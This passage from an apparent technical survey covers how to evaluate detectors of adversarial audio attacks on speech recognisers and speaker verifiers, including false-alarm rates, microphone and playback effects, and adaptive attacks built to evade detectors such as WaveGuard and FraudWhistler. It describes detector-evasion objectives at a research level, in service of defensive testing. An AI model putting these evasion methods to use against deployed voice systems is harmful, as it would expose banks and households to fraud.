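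*WaveGuard* (2021), which detects attacks by transforming the audio, uses separate recordings to set the threshold and to measure false alarms. For each recogniser, it chooses the threshold with the best accuracy on 100 pairs of harmless and attacked recordings. Because this set is balanced, a false alarm and a missed attack lower accuracy equally. The pairs contain only 50 different harmless recordings, so a threshold that flagged none of them could still have a false positive rate of up to 6%.

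#### Quiet and noisy speech

The false positive rate can vary greatly between collections of harmless speech. Wang and colleagues, who built the AdvSV 2.0 dataset, tested detectors for speaker verification on audiobooks from Libri-Light and on YouTube recordings from VoxCeleb2, which contain more background noise.

| Detector | Audiobooks flagged | YouTube recordings flagged | Attacks missed | AUC |
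|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learns only from audiobooks | 8.0% | 65.7% | 38.1% | 0.67 |
| Compares scores before and after purification | 5.2% | 17.3% | 30.0% | 0.90 |
| Their full method | 2.6% | 19.9% | 11.2% | 0.95 |

The full method learns what harmless speech looks like and flags recordings that differ too much from it. Although its training included harmless recordings from both collections, it flagged one in five harmless YouTube recordings. A bank that tested it only on audiobooks would expect to challenge about 3% of honest customers but might challenge 20%.

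A test for a home device should cover both quiet and noisy rooms, with a separate false positive rate for each, because an overall average depends on how many recordings of each kind the designer happened to collect.

#### Microphones

Ning and colleagues tried to reproduce the results of LipRead's detector, which looks for traces of ultrasonic attacks in a recording's power, autocorrelation and low-frequency amplitude. They tested it for 30 rounds on nine phones in a quiet laboratory with 40 dB of background noise.

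| Result | Phones |
|---|---|
| Over 90% success | iPhone 12, iPhone 13, iPhone 13 Pro Max, Galaxy S7, nova 7 SE 5G |
| Below 63.3% success | iPhone 14 Pro, Redmi K50 Ultra, Pixel 2, Pixel 3 |

If each phone had 30 rounds, each result has a margin of error of roughly 10 to 20 points. The gap between the two groups is too large to be chance, but small differences within a group mean little. The groups probably differ because their microphones distort ultrasound differently. Phones with similar names can fall into different groups, as the iPhone 13 Pro Max and the iPhone 14 Pro did.

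Ning and colleagues don't report a false positive rate or say exactly what counted as success. They also had a reason to look for weaknesses, because their paper presents a new ultrasonic attack. Still, a designer who had tested only the five better phones would have missed the problem.

#### Playback through the air

Playing a recording through a loudspeaker changes it even without an attack. If a test compares replayed attacks with original harmless files, a detector can do well by recognising the loudspeaker's effect on the sound rather than the attack. *Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples with Logit Noising* avoids this by replaying and re-recording the harmless files in the same way as the attacks.

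Wang and colleagues played about 93% of the attacks in AdvSV 2.0 through one of three loudspeakers and recorded them on one of three phones. They took their harmless recordings from Libri-Light and VoxCeleb2, and they don't mention replaying them. Some of their detector's success may therefore come from recognising playback. They recorded the replayed attacks in a soundproof studio with the phone 0.3 metres from the loudspeaker, so the dataset can't show how a detector would perform in a noisy room or at a greater distance.

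#### Successful and failed attacks

Many attacks stop working after playback. In the same dataset, one attack on the speaker verifier RawNet always succeeded when supplied as a file, but its success rate after playback ranged from 21.6% to 48.3%, depending on the loudspeaker and phone. On average, two-thirds of the replayed recordings no longer fooled the verifier.

The detection rate should count successful attacks separately. Suppose 300 of 1,000 attacks fool the model, and the detector flags 690 of the 700 failed attacks but only 150 of the 300 successful ones. Its overall detection rate is 84%, although it catches only half of the successful attacks. Wang and colleagues report a single miss rate for all attacks, so their results don't show whether their detector missed successful attacks more often than failed ones.

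#### Compression and different attacks

Phones, calling apps and streaming services compress sound with codecs, so test recordings should go through the codecs the device will encounter. Some researchers also use codecs as a defence, by compressing and rebuilding the audio before recognition.

*Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan, 2026) tests neural codecs, which use a trained network to convert speech into a sequence of codes. Each code refers to an entry in a list called a codebook. Using more codebooks preserves more detail, including more of the perturbation.

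The first attacks on the recognisers did not take the codec into account. With a perturbation limit of 0.001, the attack raised Whisper's word error rate from 5.25% to 38.46%. Passing the attacked audio through one of three neural codecs reduced the rate to between 8.94% and 11.07%, compared with about 19% for the conventional codecs MP3 and Opus. On another recogniser, wav2vec 2.0, MP3 instead raised the word error rate from 10.06% to 17.51%.

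In these tests, a medium number of codebooks often gave the best protection, but that advantage largely disappeared when Prescott and colleagues used an attack that approximated how the codec chooses its codes. A designer who tested only the simpler attack could have picked a setting with no particular benefit against the other one.

Another attack that accounted for the codec, but approximated it more crudely, made the defence look better than it was. With the codec EnCodec, Whisper's word error rate was 7.10% at an amplitude limit of 0.005, lower than the 10.53% that the simpler attack caused at one-fifth of the amplitude. Prescott and colleagues found that the error rate was low because the attack made little progress towards its goal.

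The study measured recognition errors on audiobook recordings and did not test a detector. But a detector's threshold can depend on the attack in the same way, so the test should include attacks not used for tuning. In *A Multiversion Programming Inspired Approach to Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples*, versions with one additional recogniser caught at least 99.8% of attacks of an unseen kind, using thresholds that flagged 3.9 to 4.8% of harmless recordings, well above the rates in the earlier table.

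Prescott and colleagues also tested harmless random noise with the same amplitude limits as the attacks. At a limit of 0.005, the noise raised Whisper's word error rate only from 5.25% to 5.51%, while the simpler attack raised it to 76.78%. Any test of a detector for faint signals needs this comparison, because a detector that flags harmless noise as often as attacks is only detecting noise.

### Detection at a fixed false positive rate

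Researchers often summarise a detector by its AUC, which covers every possible threshold. Most of those thresholds would be useless in a home because they produce far too many false alarms.

Two hypothetical detectors each have an AUC of 0.95. Detector A gives 90% of attacks a higher score than any harmless recording, but it can't distinguish the other 10% from harmless recordings at all. Detector B's scores for harmless recordings and for attacks follow separate normal distributions with the same spread.

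| False positive rate | Attacks caught by A | Attacks caught by B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% | 85% |
| 1% | 90% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 22% |
| 0.000083% (one false alarm a week) | 90% | 0.7% |

Detectors A and B perform similarly at a false positive rate of 10%. When the threshold is set to allow one false alarm a week, A still detects nearly every attack it is capable of detecting, while B detects very few.

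Similar differences occur in membership inference, in which an attacker tries to find out whether a model's training data included a particular record. *ImpMIA* (2025) compares two methods with nearly the same AUC, about 0.81, but one of them fails at low false positive rates. For this reason, *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) recommends reporting the true positive rate at a low false positive rate.

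The designer of an audio detector should first decide how many false alarms a week users will accept, then set the threshold on one set of harmless recordings and check the false positive rate on another. The main result is the share of successful attacks the detector catches at that threshold, listed separately for each attack and microphone. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* suggests calculating AUC only up to a tolerable false positive rate, which is a better way to compare detectors before choosing a threshold.

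## Testing against an attacker who knows the detector

A detection rate, even at a well-chosen false positive rate, applies only to the attacks in the test set. Researchers computed most of the attacks described so far without considering a detector. An attacker who knows the detector can design a different attack, and a high detection rate on the earlier attacks is weak evidence that the detector would catch the new one.

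### What happened to ten image detectors

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, re-tested ten detectors that seven papers had proposed for image classifiers. They considered three kinds of attacker. The first doesn't know there is a detector, and the second knows the detector and all its parameters. The third knows the detector's design and training method but not its parameters, so has to train a substitute and hope that an attack that fools the substitute also fools the real detector.

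Six of the ten detectors did significantly worse than their designers believed, even against the attacker who was unaware of them. All ten failed against the fully informed attacker. Five made the attack no harder, three made it slightly harder, and two helped only on simple images.

One detector added an extra class to the classifier for adversarial images. On handwritten digits, it caught 98.5% of attacks designed without knowledge of it. When Carlini and Wagner computed the attack on the defended classifier, every attempt succeeded, and the average change to the image was 10% larger than on the undefended one. In audio, a 10% increase in amplitude is less than 1 dB.

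A similar case comes from speech recognition, where one detector transcribed the first part of a recording separately and checked whether the result matched the start of the full transcript. Its designers tested it against some adaptive attacks, but *WaveGuard* reports that a later attack fooled it every time with very little added sound.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, conclude that resisting an attacker who doesn't know the defence is necessary but not sufficient. They also explain why more random testing doesn't help. If a system fails on one random input in a billion, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker searches for one directly. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) presents new attacks on thirteen defences whose designers had already published robustness tests.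 It argues that a convincing claim of robustness needs a strong adaptive evaluation, without claiming that the ideas behind these defences are worthless.

### Counting attacks that work and go unflagged

An attack that fools the model but sets off the alarm has failed, and so has one that avoids the alarm but leaves the model's output correct. The measure that matters is therefore the joint success rate:

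J = (attempts that fool the model and raise no alarm) / (all attempts)

Many papers report only the attack success rate s and the miss rate m. These limit J without determining it:

s + m − 1 ≤ J ≤ the smaller of s and m

If the two outcomes are independent, J is s · m. For the quiet FAKEBOB attack on MEH-FEST, that gives 0.4206 · 0.9316, or about 39%. The true figure could be a little higher because FAKEBOB stops as soon as it succeeds, so its successful attempts may contain less noise than its failed ones and be harder to detect.

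J is meaningful only alongside a false positive rate, because a detector that flags everything has a J of zero.

### A test protocol

#### State what the attacker wants, can do and knows

Carlini and colleagues consider the threat model, a statement of the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge, part of the defence. Without one, no experiment could disprove the designer's claim. An attack that exceeds the stated limits doesn't disprove it either. For an always-on perturbation, the threat model might describe an attacker who wants the classifier to output any wrong word, has a phone near the device, is limited to a perturbation of 0.02, and knows both the classifier and the detector.

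Tests should normally assume that the attacker knows how the detector works. Carlini and colleagues allow a defender to keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and an attacker can't extract it by querying the system. An attacker could probably extract a fixed alarm threshold from a consumer product by buying the device and turning up a test sound until the alarm goes off. Random noise that the detector draws afresh for each recording is a better secret, because an attacker who knows its distribution still can't predict the next draw.

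#### Include the detector in the attacker's objective

Suppose the detector raises an alarm when its score D exceeds a threshold T. The test should search for a perturbation that makes the following sum small:

(distance from the attacker's goal) + c · max(0, D(x + δ) − T), with |δ_n| ≤ ε for every sample n

The second term is zero when the detector does not flag the audio. The weight c balances fooling the model against evading the detector. If c is too small, the detector flags the result, and if it is too large, the attack never fools the model, so the evaluator has to try several values.

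The form of the penalty also matters. Carlini and Wagner found that the most obvious choice often made a detector look much more robust than it was. For example, in speech, DistriBlock's adaptive attacks were loud under one penalty schedule and much quieter under another.

#### Check that the attack optimises properly

Testing a detector against a weak attack makes it look more robust than it is. One common cause of weak attacks is gradient masking, in which the defence makes the gradient useless to the attacker without removing the harmful perturbations. Gradient-based attacks then fail, although another method could still succeed.

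Carlini and colleagues provide a checklist for this kind of testing, and a revised version of *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) goes through it item by item. According to the checklist, the evaluator should confirm that the attack has converged, try several kinds of attack, and check that the adaptive attack does better than the others, including a brute-force search. The evaluator should also plot the attack success rate against the perturbation limit.

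J should never fall on that plot as the limit rises, because every perturbation allowed at a low limit is also allowed at a higher one. If it does fall, the attack has missed perturbations that work. With no limit, the attacker could replace the whole recording with a genuine recording of the desired word. The detector would flag it only as often as it flags other harmless recordings, so J should approach one minus the false positive rate. If the curve levels off far below that, the optimisation has probably failed.

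#### Publish the whole curve

Testing at a single limit can be badly misleading. MEH-FEST missed one of 1,872 unmodified FAKEBOB attacks, which puts J at no more than 0.05%. But an attacker allowed a limit of 0.002 can also choose 0.00025, where J is about 39%. The correct value of J for a limit of 0.002 is therefore at least 39%, on the same assumption of independence.

The evaluator should plot J against the perturbation limit at a few false positive rates that users could tolerate. For a live detector, the evaluator should also plot J against the length of the signal and the share of time it plays.

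### Applying the protocol to the two rules

The quiet-confidence rule doesn't check windows in which someone speaks at a normal volume, so J for those windows equals the attack success rate, even before the attacker adapts. For Gong and colleagues' unaligned offline attack at a limit of 0.02, that rate is close to the classifier's error rate of 78.0%.

An adaptive test would matter for the moments when nobody is speaking and only the perturbation is playing. The evaluator would also optimize the perturbation so that the model outputs "silence" or stays below the confidence threshold in those moments. This might weaken the perturbation's effect on speech, or it might barely reduce that effect, since any confident output in silence is only a side effect of the attack.

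An attacker can try to evade the persistence rule by playing the signal more quietly or only some of the time. Earlier experiments give some idea of how much each change would weaken the attack.

| Change | Experiment | Attack's effect before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller lead for the wrong answer | FAKEBOB on a verifier with added noise, aiming 30% above the acceptance threshold or just at it | Success rate 49.8% → 33.5% |
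| Lower level | Always-on perturbation in step with the speech, limit 0.02 or 0.005 | Error rate 89.3% → 51.4% |
| Lower level | Muting clip on Whisper small.en, limit 0.005 or 0.0025 | Empty transcripts 97.9% → 9.4% |
| Shorter signal | Muting clip on Whisper small.en, 0.4 or 0.2 seconds | Empty transcripts 94.8% → 4.0% |

None of these experiments ran either rule, so they show what the attacker loses but not J. The first row is only indirect evidence about confidence, because a speaker verifier outputs a similarity score.

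For an always-on perturbation, leaving gaps may be much cheaper than the muting clip's results suggest. Suppose the persistence rule uses the lowest noise level in the last 10 seconds, and the attacker leaves a half-second gap every 10 seconds. A one-second command overlaps the gap 15% of the time. Even if the classifier handled all of those commands as well as clean speech, with an error rate of 3.4%, the overall error rate would be

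0.85 · 78.0% + 0.15 · 3.4% = 66.8%

The attacker loses about 11 points, a figure calculated from the offline results rather than measured, and the minimum no longer rises. The designer could replace the minimum with, for example, the level that the room exceeds 70% of the time. The attacker would then have to stay silent about 30% of the time, which would lower the error rate to roughly 56% or less. But a household that talks or watches television for most of a 10-second window would also raise that level and cause false alarms.

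The repetition search needs its own adaptive test, with an attacker who doesn't loop one waveform exactly. The attacker could switch between several perturbations instead. Computing them takes more work, and switching might make each a little less effective, but the published attacks don't show by how much.

### Detectors that change the input and compare the outputs

Three detectors for speech systems have more evidence on adaptive attacks than either rule does. Each alters the recording, runs the model again and raises an alarm if the output changes too much. Like noise flooding, they rely on attacks being easier to disturb than ordinary speech.

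#### WaveGuard: comparing transcripts

*WaveGuard* transcribes the original recording and an altered copy, then measures how much the two transcripts differ in characters. It tests five alterations. The three simple ones are lowering and restoring the sampling rate, storing each sample with fewer bits, and filtering. The other two rebuild the speech from a compact description, either a mel spectrogram or linear predictive coding (LPC), which models the vocal tract as a filter.

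All five detectors were 95 to 100% accurate against targeted attacks by someone unaware of the detector. The adaptive attack tried to produce the same target phrase in both transcripts. In the table, "level" is the perturbation's peak relative to the speech's peak.

| Alteration | Average peak of the perturbation | Level relative to the speech | Original transcribed as the target phrase | Detector's AUC |
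|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 0.0025 | −45 dB | 100% | – |
| Filtering | 0.0028 | −44 dB | 91% | 0.45 |
| Fewer bits | 0.0066 | −37 dB | 100% | 0.11 |
| Lower sampling rate | 0.010 | −33 dB | 100% | 0.31 |
| Mel spectrogram | 0.015 | −29 dB | 34% | 0.97 |
| LPC | 0.015 | −29 dB | 43% | 0.94 |
| Mel spectrogram | 0.031 | −24 dB | 53% | 0.92 |
| LPC | 0.031 | −24 dB | 72% | 0.77 |
| Mel spectrogram | 0.075 | −15 dB | 100% | 0.48 |
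| LPC | 0.066 | −17 dB | 100% | 0.21 |

Filtering added only about 1 dB to the perturbation the attacker needed. Rebuilding the speech added about 30 dB before the detector failed completely. An AUC below 0.5 means the attacked recordings changed less than the harmless ones. A two-sided threshold might catch some of these until the attacker adjusted the objective again.

*WaveGuard* doesn't report J, but its accuracy figures put an upper limit on it. With the mel spectrogram at a peak amplitude of 0.015, the detector was 95.5% accurate. If the test used 100 harmless and 100 attacked recordings, the detector made nine errors, so at most 9% of the attacks could have both worked and escaped detection. For LPC at the same amplitude, the limit is 28%. At twice the amplitude, the limits rise to 32% for the mel spectrogram and 55% for LPC.

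The experiment also shows why the optimisation needs checking. A common shortcut computes the gradient as if an alteration did nothing. This defeated filtering and bit reduction but didn't work on the mel spectrogram or LPC, so the researchers wrote versions of both that allowed a more accurate gradient. With the shortcut alone, they would have overestimated both defences. They may still have overestimated the mel defence, because the attack on it produced the target phrase in only 34% of the original recordings, and a stronger optimiser might do better.

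The result most relevant to an always-on attack comes from *WaveGuard*, which tested a universal perturbation with a limit of about 0.012. Detection accuracy was lower, at 83 to 92%, even though the test included only an attacker unaware of the detector. A universal perturbation garbles the words instead of replacing them with a very different phrase, so the transcript changes less when the detector disturbs the audio. An adaptive attacker who wants only garbled text may have an easier task than one who needs a particular sentence both before and after the disturbance.

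#### FraudWhistler: six distortions for speaker recognition

*FraudWhistler* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) applies six kinds of distortion to each recording, including loud noise, echoes and missing pieces. A classifier trained only on harmless speech then flags recordings for which the speaker recogniser's scores vary unusually.

The headline accuracy of 98.7% is a "robust accuracy", one minus J, averaged over three tasks. It counts an attack that fails on its own as a success for the defence. The table separates the figures for attackers unaware of the detector, with 500 attacks per task.

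| Task | Attacks that fooled the recogniser without a detector | Attacks missed | J | Harmless recordings flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verify a claimed identity | 83.4% | 12.2% | 2.4% | 5.7% |
| Pick one of the enrolled speakers | 76.6% | 13.8% | 0% | 5.7% |
| Pick a speaker or reject the voice | 82.8% | 6.0% | 1.6% | 7.3% |

The detector missed 12.2% of the attacks on verification, but most of the missed attacks hadn't fooled the verifier. J is the fairer measure here. The detector flagged about one in 17 harmless recordings, which is still a lot for a bank.

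In the adaptive test, the attacker knew all six distortions and averaged over their random settings. J rose with the perturbation limit and reached about 75% once the perturbation was less than 15 dB below the speech.

Wang and colleagues nevertheless report 84% accuracy in the worst case. That figure assumes someone is listening. Thirty-one volunteers each judged 60 recordings, and as the attacks became louder, the volunteers noticed more of them while the detector stopped fewer. The two rates cross at 84%. An automated telephone service has no listener, so 75% is the more relevant figure for it. The paper also describes all 60 recordings as adversarial. If so, the study can't show how often the volunteers would have rejected harmless speech.

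Before building their detector, Wang and colleagues tested 15 distortions, measuring how much more each one lowered an attack's similarity score than a harmless recording's. With added white noise, this difference shrank only from 0.68 to 0.59 when the attacker adapted. It fell from 0.34 to −0.09 with resampling and from 0.43 to −0.20 with smoothing, so these two distortions lowered the adapted attacks' scores less than those of harmless recordings. Rebuilding speech from a mel spectrogram or LPC also remained effective, which agrees with *WaveGuard*, but Wang and colleagues rejected both methods as too slow.

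#### A learned noise predictor

Bai and colleagues designed their noise predictor to purify recordings for speaker verification, but comparing the verifier's score before and after purification can also reveal attacks. With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless recordings, their best version caught 96.6% of attacks.

Those attacks were not adaptive. The adaptive test covers only purification, and the table reports its results as equal error rates. Without any defence, the ordinary attack raised the equal error rate to 69.35%.

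| Purifier | Ordinary attack | Adaptive attack | Adaptive recordings with the purifier removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 3.80% | 41.60% | 2.40% |
| Predicted noise, simply added | 6.70% | 53.30% | 1.20% |
| Predicted noise mixed in by a fixed schedule, one step | 4.45% | 11.15% | 14.60% |
| The same, two steps | 4.10% | 9.35% | 2.70% |

The two simplest purifiers perform almost as well as the others only when the attacker doesn't take them into account. In *FraudWhistler*, however, added noise was among the most durable distortions. This may be because its noise is louder, only 1 or 10 dB below the speech. A detector can use noise this loud because it needs the noisy copy only for comparison, whereas a purifier has to leave a recording that the verifier can still recognise.

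The last column suggests that these adaptive attacks might not fool a detector. With simply added noise, the attacked recordings caused many errors after purification and hardly any before it, so the verifier's score must have changed considerably, which is what the detector looks for. An attacker would have to make both scores wrong while keeping them close together, and Bai and colleagues don't report testing such an attack. Their 96.6% therefore doesn't show how well the detector works against an informed attacker.

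### Escaping every check, not just the listener

*WaveGuard* and *FraudWhistler* both treat audible noise as a disadvantage for the attacker, but whether it is one depends on who is listening. *WaveGuard*'s mel version still worked well against perturbations 29 dB below the speech, but Gong and colleagues' always-on attack at a limit of 0.02 was already louder than that, at −27 dB.

Travers, Licollari and colleagues (2021), in *On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples*, argue that researchers have focused too much on whether people can hear an attack. They say an attack can be audible if it sounds plausible to a listener, like a noisy phone line, but it must also pass every automatic check between the microphone and the model's output. They call an attack that meets both conditions "surreptitious".

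Certain attacks edit the spectrogram directly and break a mathematical symmetry that the spectrogram of any real sound has. A one-line check detected all of them, although an attacker who knows about it can evade it with a larger perturbation and more computation. Another attack hides its sound between 7 and 8 kHz, where people hear less well. It reduced a speaker identifier's accuracy to 31.3%, but a 7 kHz low-pass filter raised it to 79.3% and a 6.5 kHz filter raised it to 92%.

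Travers and colleagues then built an attack that tries to fool a speaker identifier while changing the spectrogram as little as possible. When it and an ordinary attack each lowered the identifier's accuracy to 40%, the new attack changed the spectrogram half as much, but its waveform perturbation was 1.25 times as large, or about 2 dB louder. This tradeoff worked only for perturbations up to about 0.001. The experiment measured the change in the spectrogram but didn't run a detector with a threshold, so it suggests that an attacker could make detection harder but gives no value for J.

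After a short training session, 119 people also rated recordings as normal or abnormal. At a limit of 0.001, they rated the new attack as normal almost as often as clean speech. But they rated 93.7% of commands hidden in songs as abnormal, since a bank doesn't expect a customer to play music.

The attack worked only with full access to the system. When the attacker had to use a substitute model, trying to hide the trace made it larger, because the substitute's internal processing of sound was different. That might protect a rule based on the model's confidence, but it wouldn't protect the persistence rule, because an attacker can measure a sound's level, length and repetition without access to the model.

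By this standard, the two rules should be tested together, along with the repetition search and the comparison between speech and transcript. The evaluator would add a separate penalty for each check to the attacker's objective and count an attack as successful only if it passes every check. Avoiding one check may make another harder to avoid. For example, a louder signal escapes the quiet-confidence rule but is easier to find in the background.

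#### Shared tests

Image researchers commonly start this kind of work with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that checks its own convergence. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still describes it as a popular benchmark. But AutoAttack targets a classifier's output, so anyone testing a detector would have to add the detector to the attacks' objective.

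AdvSV 2.0, the dataset of replayed attacks on speaker verifiers, lets researchers compare detectors on identical recordings. It can't replace an adaptive test, because a fixed collection contains no attacks designed against later detectors. A shared audio benchmark would need recordings, attack code, and agreed perturbation limits and false positive rates, so that researchers can compute an attack against each new detector.
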